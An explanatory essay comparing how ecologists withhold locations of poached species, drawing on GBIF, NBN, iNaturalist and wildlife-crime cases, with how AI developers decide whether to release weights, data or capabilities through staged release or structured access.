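# What hiding endangered species locations teaches about withholding hazardous AI information

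## What do ecologists hide, and why does AI raise a similar question?

Ecologists keep large public databases of where plants and animals live, but for certain species they publish only a vague location, or none at all, because people who want to collect, sell or disturb the organism could use a precise one to find it. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar decision. A model, dataset or research result may be useful to many people and also help a few do serious harm, and nobody can recall it once copies are circulating. Ecologists have been writing rules for their version of the problem since the 2000s.

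### Occurrence records and who pools them

The basic unit of these databases is the occurrence record, which documents that someone found a species at a given place and time. The record can come from a dried orchid in a museum, labeled with a place and date, or from a walker's photograph of a beetle, to which the phone usually adds coordinates automatically.

Museums and herbaria (collections of dried plants) hold the old records, and volunteers supply many of the new ones. In Britain, the Biological Records Centre's *BRC Science Review* draws on more than 140 million records from volunteers and recording schemes. According to SNSB's *GBIF Germany* (2026), the citizen-science project naturgucker is the largest German supplier of such data, ahead of the Bavarian state natural history collections. Some volunteers post photographs on iNaturalist, a website and app where other users help to identify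 the species. Others record sound. *The FrogID dataset* consists of frog calls that Australians recorded on an app and experts identified. The callers are male frogs at breeding sites, so each record also marks a place where disturbance could do particular damage.

National atlases, such as the Atlas of Living Australia and the NBN Atlas in the United Kingdom, gather the records for one country, while the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) gathers them for the world. A working group of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, recommended creating GBIF in 1999. Governments founded it in 2001 and still fund it. Its members use a common data format, so a researcher can search eighteenth-century specimens and last week's photographs together. The collection passed 3 billion records in 2024, according to GBIF's forum post *Happy💙blue year!*.

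GBIF's stated mission is to make biodiversity information freely available for science and conservation decisions, and scientists use its data in nearly five peer-reviewed publications a day. Many of them feed the records into a species distribution model, which uses statistics to predict where a species can live from the places where people have recorded it. In GBIF's guidance on sensitive species, *Current Best Practices for Generalizing Sensitive Species Occurrence Data* (2020), the Australian botanist Arthur Chapman argues that open information generally protects the environment, because it raises awareness and improves decisions, and that anyone who restricts it must justify the restriction. Even the ecologists David Lindenmayer and Ben Scheele, who want biologists to publish fewer locations, accept in *Do not publish* (2017) that open data make studies easier to repeat and help people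 to challenge building projects that threaten rare species.

### A gecko, a coordinate and a collector

An invented case shows how the same record can be both useful and harmful. A biologist finds a new species of gecko on a single limestone hill and describes it in a journal that anyone can read. The paper gives the coordinates to four decimal places of a degree, which locates the site to within about eleven metres. A dealer in rare reptiles on another continent reads the paper, flies out and spends two nights on the hill, taking sixty geckos from a population of perhaps two hundred adults.

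Suppose instead that the journal had rounded the coordinates to 0.1 degree. The dealer would then have known only that the gecko lived somewhere in a square roughly ten kilometres across. The dealer might have given up, or might have hired a local guide and found the hill a week later. Ecologists call this generalisation, which means publishing a true but less precise location.

A company might also want to quarry the hill. If the national atlas has an exact record, a planning officer who looks up the site will see that the gecko lives there. If the record is blurred, the officer may see only that the gecko lives somewhere in the district, and approve the quarry.

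Ecologists distinguish sensitive species from threatened ones. A sensitive species is one that would be at risk if its locations became public. Many threatened species do not qualify, because they are dying from pollution or habitat loss, which can harm them whether or not anyone knows where they live. *Reproducibility in ecology and evolution*, a set of minimum standards for sharing data, therefore warns researchers that a species' place on the Red List, the international inventory of species at risk of extinction, does not by itself justify withholding its locations. Chapman expects a proper list of sensitive species to be much shorter than any list of rare and threatened ones, and notes that some organisms are in more danger from people who destroy them unknowingly than from people who come looking for them.

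The species that do qualify tend to be collectable, easy to find again, or both. Herbaria seem more willing than mammal or insect collections to restrict their records, and Chapman suggests this is because plants stay in place. His recurring examples include orchids, cycads and cacti, along with falcon nests and bat roosts. In an extreme case, the state of New South Wales releases no records for the Wollemi pine, a rare Australian conifer. Sensitivity can end, so Chapman wants every restricted record to carry a written reason and a review date.

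### How the practice developed

The exact locations of rare or commercially valuable species were a problem for GBIF from the beginning, because it exists to publish data but depends on institutions that may not want to publish all of theirs. In early 2006 it began a consultation, with an online survey followed by expert workshops. Chapman delivered a report on the results in April 2007, and in 2008 GBIF published a guide he wrote with O. Grafton. They meant it as a template for museums and national bodies to use in writing their own policies. Fewer did so than GBIF had hoped, though the South African National Biodiversity Institute and the Atlas of Living Australia both did.

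The subject reached a much wider audience in May 2017, when Lindenmayer and Scheele urged readers of the journal *Science* to stop routinely publishing where rare species live. Other scientists replied in July with *Publish openly but responsibly* (2017). Lindenmayer and Scheele, now joined by Glenn Ehmke, ended the exchange with *Publish openly but responsibly--Response* (2017). Chapman's revised guide followed in November 2020. It drew on a decade of experience at the institutions that had adopted the first guide, and it kept the presumption in favour of release. When GBIF announced the revised guide, it said that records of such species should be "as available as possible and as protected as necessary".

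### True information that helps someone do harm

*Why don't we share data and code?*, a review of data sharing in ecology and evolution, treats the locations of poached species as a case of the "dual-use" dilemma, a term it traces to the fear that terrorists would exploit biological data. Lindenmayer and Scheele use the same term.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a more general term, "information hazard," in *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). He defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, when that information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sets aside lies and errors, which do harm in other ways. He catalogues information hazards but leaves open how their harms weigh against the benefits of knowledge.

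Three types of hazard in Bostrom's catalogue apply to both geckos and AI. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The gecko's coordinates would also qualify. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a prepared person can use without the specifics. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough. A practised reptile hunter may only need to learn that the gecko lives on limestone in a certain province. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public, because a person who wants to do harm has many options and a hint shortens the search. The gecko examples are an inference, since Bostrom illustrates these types with weapons and microbes.

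Bostrom adds that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because people infer that whatever somebody hides must be valuable. Yet Chapman tells holders of ecological data never to leave a withheld field blank, and offers model wording which states that the locality is missing to protect the species from over-collection. Honest users would misread the data without that notice, but dealers can also use it to learn which species are worth pursuing.

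The harm a disclosure does depends on what the wrongdoer could already do. People who assess the risks of AI use the term "uplift" for how much a piece of information or a model adds to what a wrongdoer could have done without it. A hunter who grew up beside the gecko's hill gets no uplift from the journal, but the foreign dealer gets a great deal. Chapman's guide includes much the same test, under which data holders consider whether the location is already public or already known to the people likely to do the damage. Its rule is that information readily available elsewhere cannot count as sensitive. On Bostrom's account, that rule is a little too generous, because repeating a public fact can still draw attention to it.

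### What an AI developer can withhold

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. The best-known kind, the language model, learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. People can also use these skills to do harm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups the malicious uses under criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons risks.

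A museum with a sensitive record has one kind of thing to hide. An AI developer has at least four.

Research findings and methods are the most familiar kinds of hazardous AI information. A laboratory might withhold a new training technique or a reliable way to bypass a model's safety rules. Another team may rediscover such knowledge, perhaps after learning only that it works.

Training data are the text, images, code or measurements from which a model learns. A file of dangerous biological measurements could be hazardous in itself, but there is a second reason for holding data back. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a person who has the data and the training code can run the training again and change it on the way, for example by removing the part that penalises unsafe behaviour. (The person also needs the computing power, which for a large model is expensive.)

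Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is said to have open weights. Anyone can then download and modify it, including by retraining it to do things its developer tried to prevent, and the developer cannot recall it.

The last kind is a particular ability of a model that the developer offers as a service. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, answers users' requests, and can refuse some requests or users. Shevlane recounts that Google did this with facial recognition in one of its cloud products. The product recognised only a fixed set of celebrities, and only certain customers could use the feature.

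Developers can release some of these and withhold others. A company may publish the code that runs a model but keep the weights private, or publish the weights but say little about the data, so OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes openness as a spectrum. Some partial releases are of little use to anyone. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT gave offensive answers, so they released the model without the final piece of code that produces text. Shevlane judges that this achieved very little, because users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot.

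### Releasing slowly, or lending without giving

Two further practices need a definition, because both are attempts to escape the plain choice between publishing and hiding.

Staged release means releasing a model in steps, to more users or in stronger versions, while watching for harm. The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and that is tiny by today's standards. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI therefore first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (weights). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI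 watched online forums for signs of misuse, found very few, and shared the larger versions with outside research groups under contract.

Each of those steps was irreversible, since each made another file of weights public. A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterwards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked them twelve days later.

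Structured access means letting people use a model through a service that its developer controls, without handing over the model itself. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a company that does not want its model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to bypass the use controls, and the simplest of these is to keep the weights on a secure server. Unlike a publisher, a developer using structured access can later withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

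Structured access often involves tiered access, which gives people different levels of detail or capability depending on who they are and what they need. Ecologists do this too. Under Chapman's scheme, the public sees an approximate location for the gecko, and a researcher who signs a licence agreement may see which hill it lives on.

### How far the comparison can go

The resemblance is worth pursuing, but with caution, because a location can be shared in a less precise form and some other kinds of information can't. Knowing only which ten-kilometre square the gecko lives in is still useful for mapping the region's reptiles, but of little use for a two-night raid. Shevlane argues that withholding part of the information works well for facts like this and badly for "how to" information such as weapon designs or software, because the user ends up knowing either too little to do anything or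 enough to do everything. Lindenmayer and Scheele make a similar point when they compare ecology with research on dangerous pathogens. They judge that ecologists have the easier task, since an ecology paper can usually leave out its coordinates and remain good science, while a paper on what makes a virus more virulent has little left without its methods.

A rule may therefore work for geckos because geckos are an easy case. Ecological practice can suggest rules for AI, such as asking what the likely wrongdoer already knows or giving every restriction a review date, but showing that they would work for AI requires evidence about AI models and the people who misuse them. The question is which of the ecologists' rules still make sense when the thing to be protected is not a location.

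## Do poachers actually use published locations?

The dealer who flew out to the gecko's hill is fictional, and showing that real dealers behave that way is surprisingly hard. For a published coordinate to have caused a theft, the thief must have had it, followed it to the site, and had no other easy way of finding the place. There is good evidence that some poachers have carried published locations, but much less evidence that they needed them to find the sites.

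### What police found on the poachers

The strongest single case comes from South Africa. On 14 July 2015, a ranger in the Knersvlakte Nature Reserve, north of Cape Town, stopped a Spanish couple with backpacks full of succulents, fleshy, water-storing plants that collectors prize. Police raided the couple's guesthouse the next morning and found 14 more boxes. *South Africa's plant poaching epidemic* (Trenchard, 2022) puts the haul at 2,248 plants, including 439 from threatened species and more than 200 of kinds that grow wild only in that reserve. *Big Illegal Market For Little Critters* (Steyn, 2015) reports that the couple had also collected in the Northern Cape and southern Namibia. Under a plea bargain, they received suspended prison terms and a fine of two million rand, the heaviest sentence the Western Cape had ever imposed for a crime against plants.

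The room was also full of printouts. According to High Country News, which drew on an investigation by Yale Environment 360, they included pictures and detailed maps from social media and iSpot, a citizen-science site, as well as pages from JSTOR Global Plants, an online collection of museum specimens. The couple turned out to be running a website that sold poached plants.

Almost nothing else in the literature links named public databases to people in the act of poaching, but none of these accounts matches a plant in the boxes to a page in the pile. A specimen page also helps a thief recognise a plant, and people who sold African succulents for a living presumably knew other collectors who could tell them where to go.

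*Endangered by Research* (Guterman, 2006) also reports that Brazilian officials once caught smugglers with copies of papers by the tarantula specialist Rogerio Bertani. Paul Gildenhuys, who has spent years investigating plant crime for CapeNature, the Western Cape's conservation agency, told Trenchard that commercial operators turn up with reams of information on their target species, often including lists of GPS coordinates taken from the hidden data that cameras and phones store with a photograph. This is his impression and isn't based on a count.

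Poachers have since switched from printouts to phones. Viljoen-Castlemaine and Kohler (2025), in *Losing ground*, a policy brief for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, report that phones seized from South African poachers held GPS pins and satellite images. They add that poachers used to take precise localities from scientific articles and from iNaturalist, where the coordinates are now usually obscured. A pin is weaker evidence than a printout that poachers use published locations, because it doesn't show where the coordinates came from. Someone may have copied them from a database or recorded them on an earlier visit to the plants.

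Lindenmayer and Scheele describe a case from their own fieldwork in Australia. They found the pink-tailed worm-lizard, an endangered reptile that looks like a snake, on private farms, and their research permits required them to upload the records to a public wildlife atlas. Soon afterwards, people looking for the lizard trespassed on the farms and damaged the rocky outcrops where it lives. The two ecologists state in an article carried by the World Economic Forum (2017) that the intruders had scoured online atlases, but they do not explain how they know, so their case rests on the timing. The atlas is a likely source, because farmland is a less obvious place to look for rare reptiles than a famous reserve. Still, this is one episode, reported by two people who were arguing for secrecy, and they do not say that anybody took a lizard.

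### From the journal to the pet shop

Most of the systematic research starts with animals on sale and works back to the journals. In *The Rush for the Rare*, Altherr and Lameter (2020) looked for newly described reptiles and amphibians in the European pet trade. They began with a database of species that German traders had offered between September 2017 and September 2018 on five websites, in five Facebook groups and at five trade shows. In the summer of 2020 they searched the most important website again for phrases such as "new species" and "first time". They kept only the 43 species that scientists had described since 2008 and that CITES, the treaty that regulates international wildlife trade, did not cover.

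Altherr and Lameter examined ten of the 43 species closely. The original descriptions of all ten gave precise GPS data. One, the Persian striped skink, was on sale in Germany three months after its description came out, although scientists knew of only two places where it lived. Six others reached the market in roughly one to three years, and the remaining three in about eight. These times are upper limits, since a species may have been on sale before they noticed it.

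The fact that all ten species had published coordinates is weak evidence that dealers used them. Altherr and Lameter chose the ten partly because they had reached the market soon after description, and had no comparison group of new species that were never sold. Taxonomists have normally published coordinates. If, for example, nine descriptions in ten include them, ten species picked at random would all have published coordinates about one time in three (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), even if no dealer had ever read the descriptions.

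Two species that Altherr and Lameter mention only in passing are arguably better evidence than the skink. Scientists described the fringed leaf frog in 1957 and the Borneo earless monitor, a lizard, in 1877. Both turned up in trade after researchers published new localities for them. Since neither animal was new to science, novelty can't explain the sales, and the published locations seem a more plausible cause than they do for the skink. But a paper announcing a new locality also reminds collectors that the animal exists, which could explain the sales too.

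The broadest survey, *Thousands of reptile species threatened by under-regulated global trade* (2020), measures the share of reptile species in trade. Marshall, Strine and Hughes searched 151 reptile-selling websites in five languages for the names of all 11,050 known reptile species. They added archived pages from the website that listed the most species, and combined the results with US import records and the CITES trade database. They found 133 of the 2,437 species described after 1999 in trade, or 5.5%, compared with 36% of all reptile species. For the 92 new species whose first appearance in trade they could date, the average gap after description was a little over eight years. Eleven were in trade by the year after their description.

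Marshall and colleagues conclude that the market actively uses species descriptions to find animals. That may well be true of the eleven, but it fits the rest of the numbers poorly, because a dealer who has coordinates does not need eight years to find a species. The contrast between 5.5% and 36% is unfair to their case, because new species have had less time to reach the market, and some may be sold under the name of an older species they were once grouped with. Still, they found no trade in about nineteen out of twenty new reptiles, and they did not test whether the traded ones were more likely to have published coordinates.

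Marshall and colleagues cite earlier work claiming that collectors have used species descriptions to harvest the entire wild populations of at least 21 species. Lindenmayer and Scheele give a similar count but make a weaker claim that is easier to believe, that poachers have targeted more than 20 newly described reptiles, "potentially leading to extinction in the wild".

The worry goes back at least to a May 2006 letter in *Science*, in which Bryan Stuart, L. Lee Grismer and two colleagues warned that describing a species could endanger it. One of their three examples was a warty newt, known from only two streams in Laos, that Stuart had described in 2002. He later found it for sale online and learned that German and Japanese collectors had hired local people to catch it. According to Mongabay's *The dark side of new species discovery*, dealers had in effect used the paper as a "roadmap".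 Stuart told Guterman that he suspected the paper because nothing else about the newt had appeared in print. This is a sensible inference, but villagers may already have known the streams.

Another of the three examples was challenged within months. Grismer had described *Goniurosaurus luii*, a gecko from southern China, in 1999, and it was soon selling for $1,500. Later visitors told Grismer that the site looked as if a bomb had hit it. But in *Science* that August, the zoologist Lukáš Kratochvíl argued that commercial collectors had probably wiped out the population at the published site before the description was published. Japanese researchers had already studied specimens from pet dealers, and the man who collected the reference specimen had heard of the gecko from people in the trade. Stuart and Grismer (2006) conceded in reply that the trade had been heavy beforehand, but pointed out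 that the gecko's American price had jumped from about $500 to about $1,500 as soon as it had its own name. So the description seems to have increased demand, but its coordinates gave the trade little new information.

Ecologists kept citing the gecko anyway. Lindenmayer and Scheele cited it in 2017. Tulloch, Auerbach and colleagues cited it in *A decision tree for assessing the risks and benefits* (2018), even though they call much of the evidence that publishing data causes declines "anecdotal" and find few instances of a direct link. They do accept that poaching has driven species into decline, and in some cases to extinction.

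### Demand without directions

An announcement can draw dealers to a species without revealing where to find it. ConservationBytes' *How much is that iguana in the window?* (2020), written by researchers who investigated the trade, describes a case from Saba, a small Dutch island in the Caribbean. In 2011 a conservation foundation there announced that researchers were working to establish the island's black iguanas as a separate species. Dealers were soon advertising "Saba black dragons" at a few thousand dollars a pair, while an ordinary green iguana cost $50. Saba had never issued an export permit for the animals. Dealers said they came from Sint Maarten and Barbados, where the only wild iguanas are introduced ones of little value. Genetic tests later confirmed that some of the traded animals came illegally from Saba, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Illegal trade in Saban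 iguana confirmed* (2022).

The investigators blame the 2011 announcement, which dealers repeated in their marketing, rather than the formal description, which wasn't published until 2020. Coordinates played no part, because the island's name was all anyone needed to find the species. This looks like what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, which rounding coordinates does not reduce.

Withholding locations has had mixed results in the few known cases. Scientists described a Chinese newt in 2016 and withheld its location, but ConservationBytes reports that it still quickly entered the trade. Other scientists described a "living rock" cactus from Mexico in 1992 and gave only a vague location. Guterman reports that it survived untouched for about a decade, but by 2002 poachers had found the site and removed almost every plant. Scientists then found two more sites and did not publish them, and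 in 2003 an experienced cactus enthusiast searched without finding any plants.

A Tanzanian viper has done better so far. Its discoverers described it without saying where it lived. In Living on Earth's *The Web Imperils Endangered Species* (2017), the journalist Adam Welz says they told him they had no evidence of poachers finding it. The vague description may also have protected the cactus for ten years, so even that case doesn't show that secrecy is useless. These species aren't typical, though, because scientists are most likely to hide the locations of species they already expect poachers to want.

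### Other ways to find a plant

Some poachers know more than the databases contain. When Steyn asked who the poachers were, Gildenhuys listed scientists first, then professional traders and hired couriers. CapeNature had caught a Japanese specialist in dwarf aloes and a German doctor who was a world expert on orchids. In 2004 it caught a group of beetle experts with 232 rare stag beetles. They had written a book on beetles and had a species named after them. Experts like these can tell from the landscape where a species is likely to live, and they might even qualify for access to non-public records.

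Traders can also find a species before scientists do. A commercial dealer smuggled a Peruvian slipper orchid into the United States in 2002 and showed it to botanists, who had not known it existed. A year later, an orchid expert found four of its sites stripped bare, Guterman reports. *Using Google Trends to Determine Current, Past, and Future Trends* cites cases of reptile species that were well established in the pet trade before anyone had formally described them.

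The South African plant trade has changed greatly since the 2015 arrests, and it now provides the best evidence of how poachers find plants at scale. CapeNature, cited in Moneyweb's *More than 2.5m succulents seized from poachers* (2026), says authorities in the Western Cape have seized about 2.5 million succulents since 2018, probably less than a quarter of the number poached. Poachers have most often targeted *Conophytum*, a genus of dwarf succulents that look like pebbles. An expert told the Daily Maverick (2025) that eleven of its species are now functionally extinct in the wild.

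Foreign collectors used to come and dig up the plants themselves. When the pandemic closed the borders in 2020, buyers began hiring people locally, and residents of the succulent region became the main harvesters, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Demand for South African succulents cultivates criminality and threatens biodiversity*. Locals gain little from a database of plant locations. But Viljoen-Castlemaine and Kohler find that the networks now also recruit in Zimbabwe, Malawi, Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and that buyers or middlemen tell these harvesters where to go. Hiring diggers therefore shifts the need for location data to the buyer, whose sources are harder to trace.

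The newest target is *Clivia mirabilis*, a critically endangered lily that grows only in and around the Oorlogskloof Nature Reserve in the Northern Cape. It first appeared in seizures in late 2023. By August 2025 poachers had taken an estimated 15,502 plants, and more than half of the surveyed population had disappeared in one year. On 20 April 2024, four men from Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo dug up 303 plants, according to the National Prosecuting Authority's *Foreign nationals sentenced for illegal harvesting of endangered plants*. Removals rose sharply that month, and Viljoen-Castlemaine and Kohler suggest that the first seizures may have stimulated demand at the same time as drier weather made the terrain easier to reach.

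Anyone who looks up this lily learns the name of the reserve. Exact coordinates would still shorten a poacher's search, but the buyers don't seem to depend on scientific databases to find the plants. Viljoen-Castlemaine and Kohler found videos on Chinese social media that showed satellite images of the reserve and photographs of poachers at work there. In one video, a collector boasts of owning 800 to 1,000 of the plants.

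Public records may still help traffickers find a species even where databases obscure its coordinates. According to the same brief, traffickers combine the place names that users attach to posts, recognisable hills in the background of photographs, and citizen-science sightings that they check against one another. A distinctive ridge in a photograph of a rare plant can reveal a site that the database has blurred.

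The seizure figures also can't be used to tell whether obscuring coordinates helped. Authorities confiscated about 298,000 *Conophytum* plants in 2022, but only 28,051 in the first half of 2025. Viljoen-Castlemaine and Kohler attribute the drop to criminals switching to other plants after CITES listed the whole genus in 2023, and to fewer plants being left to steal. They doubt that the trade itself has shrunk.

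Poachers sometimes find animals by asking around. In November 2025 a Spanish visitor was staying in Klawer, a small west-coast town, when somebody told the police that a person was enquiring about armadillo girdled lizards. Officers found 22 of the lizards and a tortoise in the visitor's hotel room. The National Prosecuting Authority's *Spanish national forfeits half a million rands* (2026) records the explanation that a stranger had sold him the animals. That explanation is convenient for a man accused of poaching, but someone did report the enquiries, and making them required no published data.

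### A study that would settle it

Answering this question requires comparing published locations with similar unpublished ones. None of the studies above makes this comparison, so the designs that follow are suggestions.

To test whether hiding locations protects new species, researchers could compare the fate of species described before a journal changed its rules on publishing coordinates with the fate of those described after. Comparing species described with and without coordinates could mislead, because authors tend to hide the species that they expect poachers to want, so the hidden ones could easily fare worse even if hiding worked. Lindenmayer and Scheele note that *Zootaxa*, which publishes many descriptions of new species, has begun to print some without locations.

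Sample size is a bigger obstacle. Suppose hiding coordinates halved the share of newly described reptile species that end up in trade, from 5.5% to 2.75%. By the standard formula, a study would need about 800 species in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Scientists describe roughly 120 reptile species a year, so reaching 1,600 would take more than thirteen years. The study would then have to wait most of another decade for the species that are slower to enter trade.

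Comparing sites within one species would be faster. Suppose a database already planned to publish the exact locations of a succulent's many known colonies. It could publish a random half exactly and round the other half to 0.1 degree. Rangers who don't know which half a colony is in would then count the plants at every colony for several years. Succulents suit this test because they don't move and a poacher who digs one up leaves a hole. The difference in losses between the halves would measure the uplift that exact locations give poachers, much as AI uplift trials compare people with and without access to a model.

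The colonies would need to be far enough apart that a poacher who visits a published one does not find a hidden one. The study would not expose any site that the database had meant to protect, and the organisers could hide every location as soon as the published half began to lose more plants than the hidden half.

A cheaper investigation could start with the phones police already hold. The fifth decimal place of a degree corresponds to about a metre, and ordinary GPS readings vary by several metres. A pin dropped on the spot will therefore almost never match a public record to the last digit, as a copied pin should. Checking seized pins against iNaturalist, the national atlases and the journals would show how many were copied directly from published data, although it would miss any that a poacher had worked out from a photograph. It could not show whether the poachers would have found the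 plants anyway, so the randomised comparison would still be necessary.

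## How do databases and journals decide which locations to hide?

The people who run databases cannot wait for a trial like that. A herbarium must decide which coordinates to show the public when it uploads its orchid records, usually without knowing whether a poacher will ever look at them. GBIF's first guide, in 2008, relied heavily on criteria that agencies in Britain and New South Wales had already written for this purpose. Chapman's revised version has four criteria, each with a few yes-or-no questions.

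### An orchid goes through GBIF's criteria

The four criteria are risk of harm, impact of harm, sensitivity of the data, and the decision on release. Risk and impact concern the species, so one expert body can assess them for everyone and put the species on what Chapman calls a trigger list. A listing is only a prompt for data holders to stop and think. They then have to apply the other two criteria to each record, because a vague record and an exact one of the same species may need different treatment.

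A hypothetical slipper orchid has about 900 plants in five colonies on wooded limestone hills, and a sixth colony grows across the national border. A botanist has just mapped the first five colonies for the national herbarium, which also has a specimen of the orchid from 1931.

To assess the risk of harm, the herbarium asks whether people harm the orchid, whether there is evidence that they have done so recently, and whether publishing the data would make harm more likely. Rangers found forty fresh holes in one colony last spring, so the answer to the first two questions is yes. The answer to the third is also yes, because the plants never move and nobody can see them from a path, so coordinates would save a collector days of walking.

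Asking whether data would make the harm more likely rules out many species. Chapman's example is a plant at risk from *Phytophthora*, a disease that forestry vehicles carry on their wheels. People cause this harm, but publishing the plant's coordinates would not make it more likely, because the drivers are not looking for the plant. The guide is less strict about evidence of past harm. One of its scenarios is a species with no established record of harm that published data would put at greater risk, so a newly described reptile could qualify before anyone had stolen one.

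The impact of harm depends on how well the species can recover. A common woodland flower might lose forty plants and replace them in a season or two, but this orchid grows slowly and has few plants to spare. Chapman also asks whether the species is vulnerable everywhere it lives. The colony across the border is in a fenced garden with a warden, so the neighbouring country has little reason to hide its location.

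The herbarium next considers its own data. The botanist's coordinates would lead a stranger to the plants. The herbarium can publish the 1931 label online unchanged because it gives the location only as "hills north of the town". Chapman then asks what the public and the likely collectors already know. One colony grows beside a car park with a signboard about it, so hiding its location would not protect it.

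The other four colonies are harder to decide. Suppose that local villagers know where they are and foreign collectors don't. Publishing the coordinates adds little risk if villagers are digging up the plants for a buyer, as many harvesters in South Africa now do, but a great deal if collectors fly in to take them. The herbarium has to guess which group it is dealing with before it can tick yes or no.

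Two more questions concern indirect damage. The first is whether disclosure would harm a relationship that conservation depends on, such as one with a farmer who let the botanist in on condition that nobody else came. The second is whether someone could work out the location by combining the record with other public information. If the orchid grows only beside limestone springs, and a geological map shows every spring, someone may be able to find it from a blurred record as easily as from an exact one.

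Whoever decides on release first asks whether withholding the data would itself increase the risk of harm. In this example, a timber company is planning a track through the hills and will check only the public atlas. The herbarium has to weigh the risk that the company will bulldoze the plants against the risk that collectors will take them. Chapman gives no formula for this, saying only that the decision should be made "on balance" and documented. The herbarium publishes the exact location of the car-park colony, rounds the other four locations to 0.1 degree, and sends the exact records to the forestry authority.

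### Who has to justify what

Under Chapman's presumption of release, anyone who wants to hide information has to justify doing so, and the written reason and review date are meant to keep that burden on them. If the stated reason is over-collection, and nurseries later sell large numbers of cheap seedlings, anyone who reads the record can see that the reason no longer applies. The interval before a review depends on the case. Some data holders restrict records only until they have published their own paper. Australia's environment department tells its data custodians to review datasets every two to five years. Chapman also says that holders should reconsider a restriction whenever a researcher asks for the exact data.

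When the guide came out, Darwin Core, the standard format for exchanging biodiversity records, had no field for the reason for a restriction or for its review date. Chapman proposed new fields and told data holders to use the general remarks field in the meantime. A database cannot readily list expired restrictions when their review dates are in free-text remarks, so those dates are easy to forget.

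Under Chapman's rule that public information cannot be sensitive, the least careful institution holding a specimen in effect decides for all the others whether its location stays hidden. Botanists often split a collection and send duplicates, usually four to six but occasionally more than 80, to other institutions. The home herbarium may blur the coordinates in its record while a herbarium abroad, unaware that the species is at risk, publishes them in full. The location then no longer counts as sensitive. Some aggregators do not try to prevent this. iDigBio, an online portal that pools specimen records, accepts data as they come and leaves any masking to the institutions that supply them.

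Chapman proposes a worldwide trigger list linked to GBIF's catalogue of species names. No such list existed in 2020. It would have to record places as well as species, because a plant that is endangered in its home country can be a weed in another, where people need exact locations to remove it. Even within Australia, each state had its own policy on which species to protect and how to share their data, and Chapman thought a consistent national policy was some way off.

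### Britain's list of sensitive species

The United Kingdom has standardised these decisions more than most countries. The National Biodiversity Network (NBN), the partnership behind the NBN Atlas, used to let each organisation that supplied records decide which locations to hide. Now, under NBN's *Sensitive Species Policy*, last reviewed in 2018, experts on each group of organisms use ten shared criteria to draw up lists of sensitive species for the whole atlas. According to NBN's *Sensitive data*, suppliers submit their most precise records and the atlas automatically blurs the locations of listed species. Each UK country has its own list, so a species can be listed as sensitive in Wales but not in Scotland.

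NBN states that rarity, legal protection or a place in a Red Data Book is not enough to justify hiding a species' location. Its examples show how hiding the location of every threatened species would do harm. Landowners who don't know that rare beetles live in dead wood clear and burn it. Town badgers are often safer when sympathetic neighbours watch over their setts. The main danger to a pond full of great crested newts may be a builder, who could learn about them from a public record. NBN also gives a legal reason for sharing locations. Damaging wildlife on a protected site is an offence only if it is intentional, and someone who has been told exactly what lives there can't plead ignorance.

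NBN's evidence test is stricter than GBIF's. NBN wants evidence of current or recent harm, or at least an analysis of how likely misuse is and what effect it would have, and it rejects "an assertion or feeling of harm". It doubts that the remaining fear of badger baiting and egg collecting justifies secrecy in places where these were once common but are now virtually unknown.

A list can also restrict only some of a species' records. Killarney fern has two life stages. Gardeners prize one and dig it up, but the other is more common and interests almost nobody, so NBN sees little reason to hide it. The golden oriole needs protection from egg collectors and birdwatchers when it breeds, so a list can restrict its records for only those dates. The large blue butterfly needs no secrecy at its reintroduction sites because wardens guard them. Members of the network can contest any listing by submitting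 evidence to a panel of experts, which aims to resolve the dispute within 30 days. The trust that runs the network makes the final decision.

A central list means that small recording societies don't each have to decide what to hide, and outsiders can inspect it more easily. But it loses some of the detail that GBIF's questions about individual records are meant to capture. NBN partly addresses this by letting suppliers exempt individual records from blurring when they think the place or season makes the exact location harmless to publish.

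### How iNaturalist changed its rule

iNaturalist began with the kind of rule that NBN rejects. Ken-ichi (2011), in *conservation status, obscured coordinates, ranges*, a message from one of the site's developers, told users that it had begun hiding exact coordinates for every species between Near Threatened and Critically Endangered on the Red List. Within days, users pointed out that collectors don't shop from the Red List. One of them studied the strawberry poison dart frog, which was in the safest category, Least Concern, and was also among the most heavily imported dart frogs. Another had watched holes appear where orchids and wild bulbs used to grow.

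Scott Loarie, who also worked on the site, replied that a third party such as the Red List should choose the species, because otherwise the choice "could get pretty arbitrary". This is reasonable, since outside experts assign threat status and a website that uses it doesn't have to guess what criminals want. But threat status measures the risk of extinction from any cause, while the decision to hide a location should depend on the risk from publishing it.

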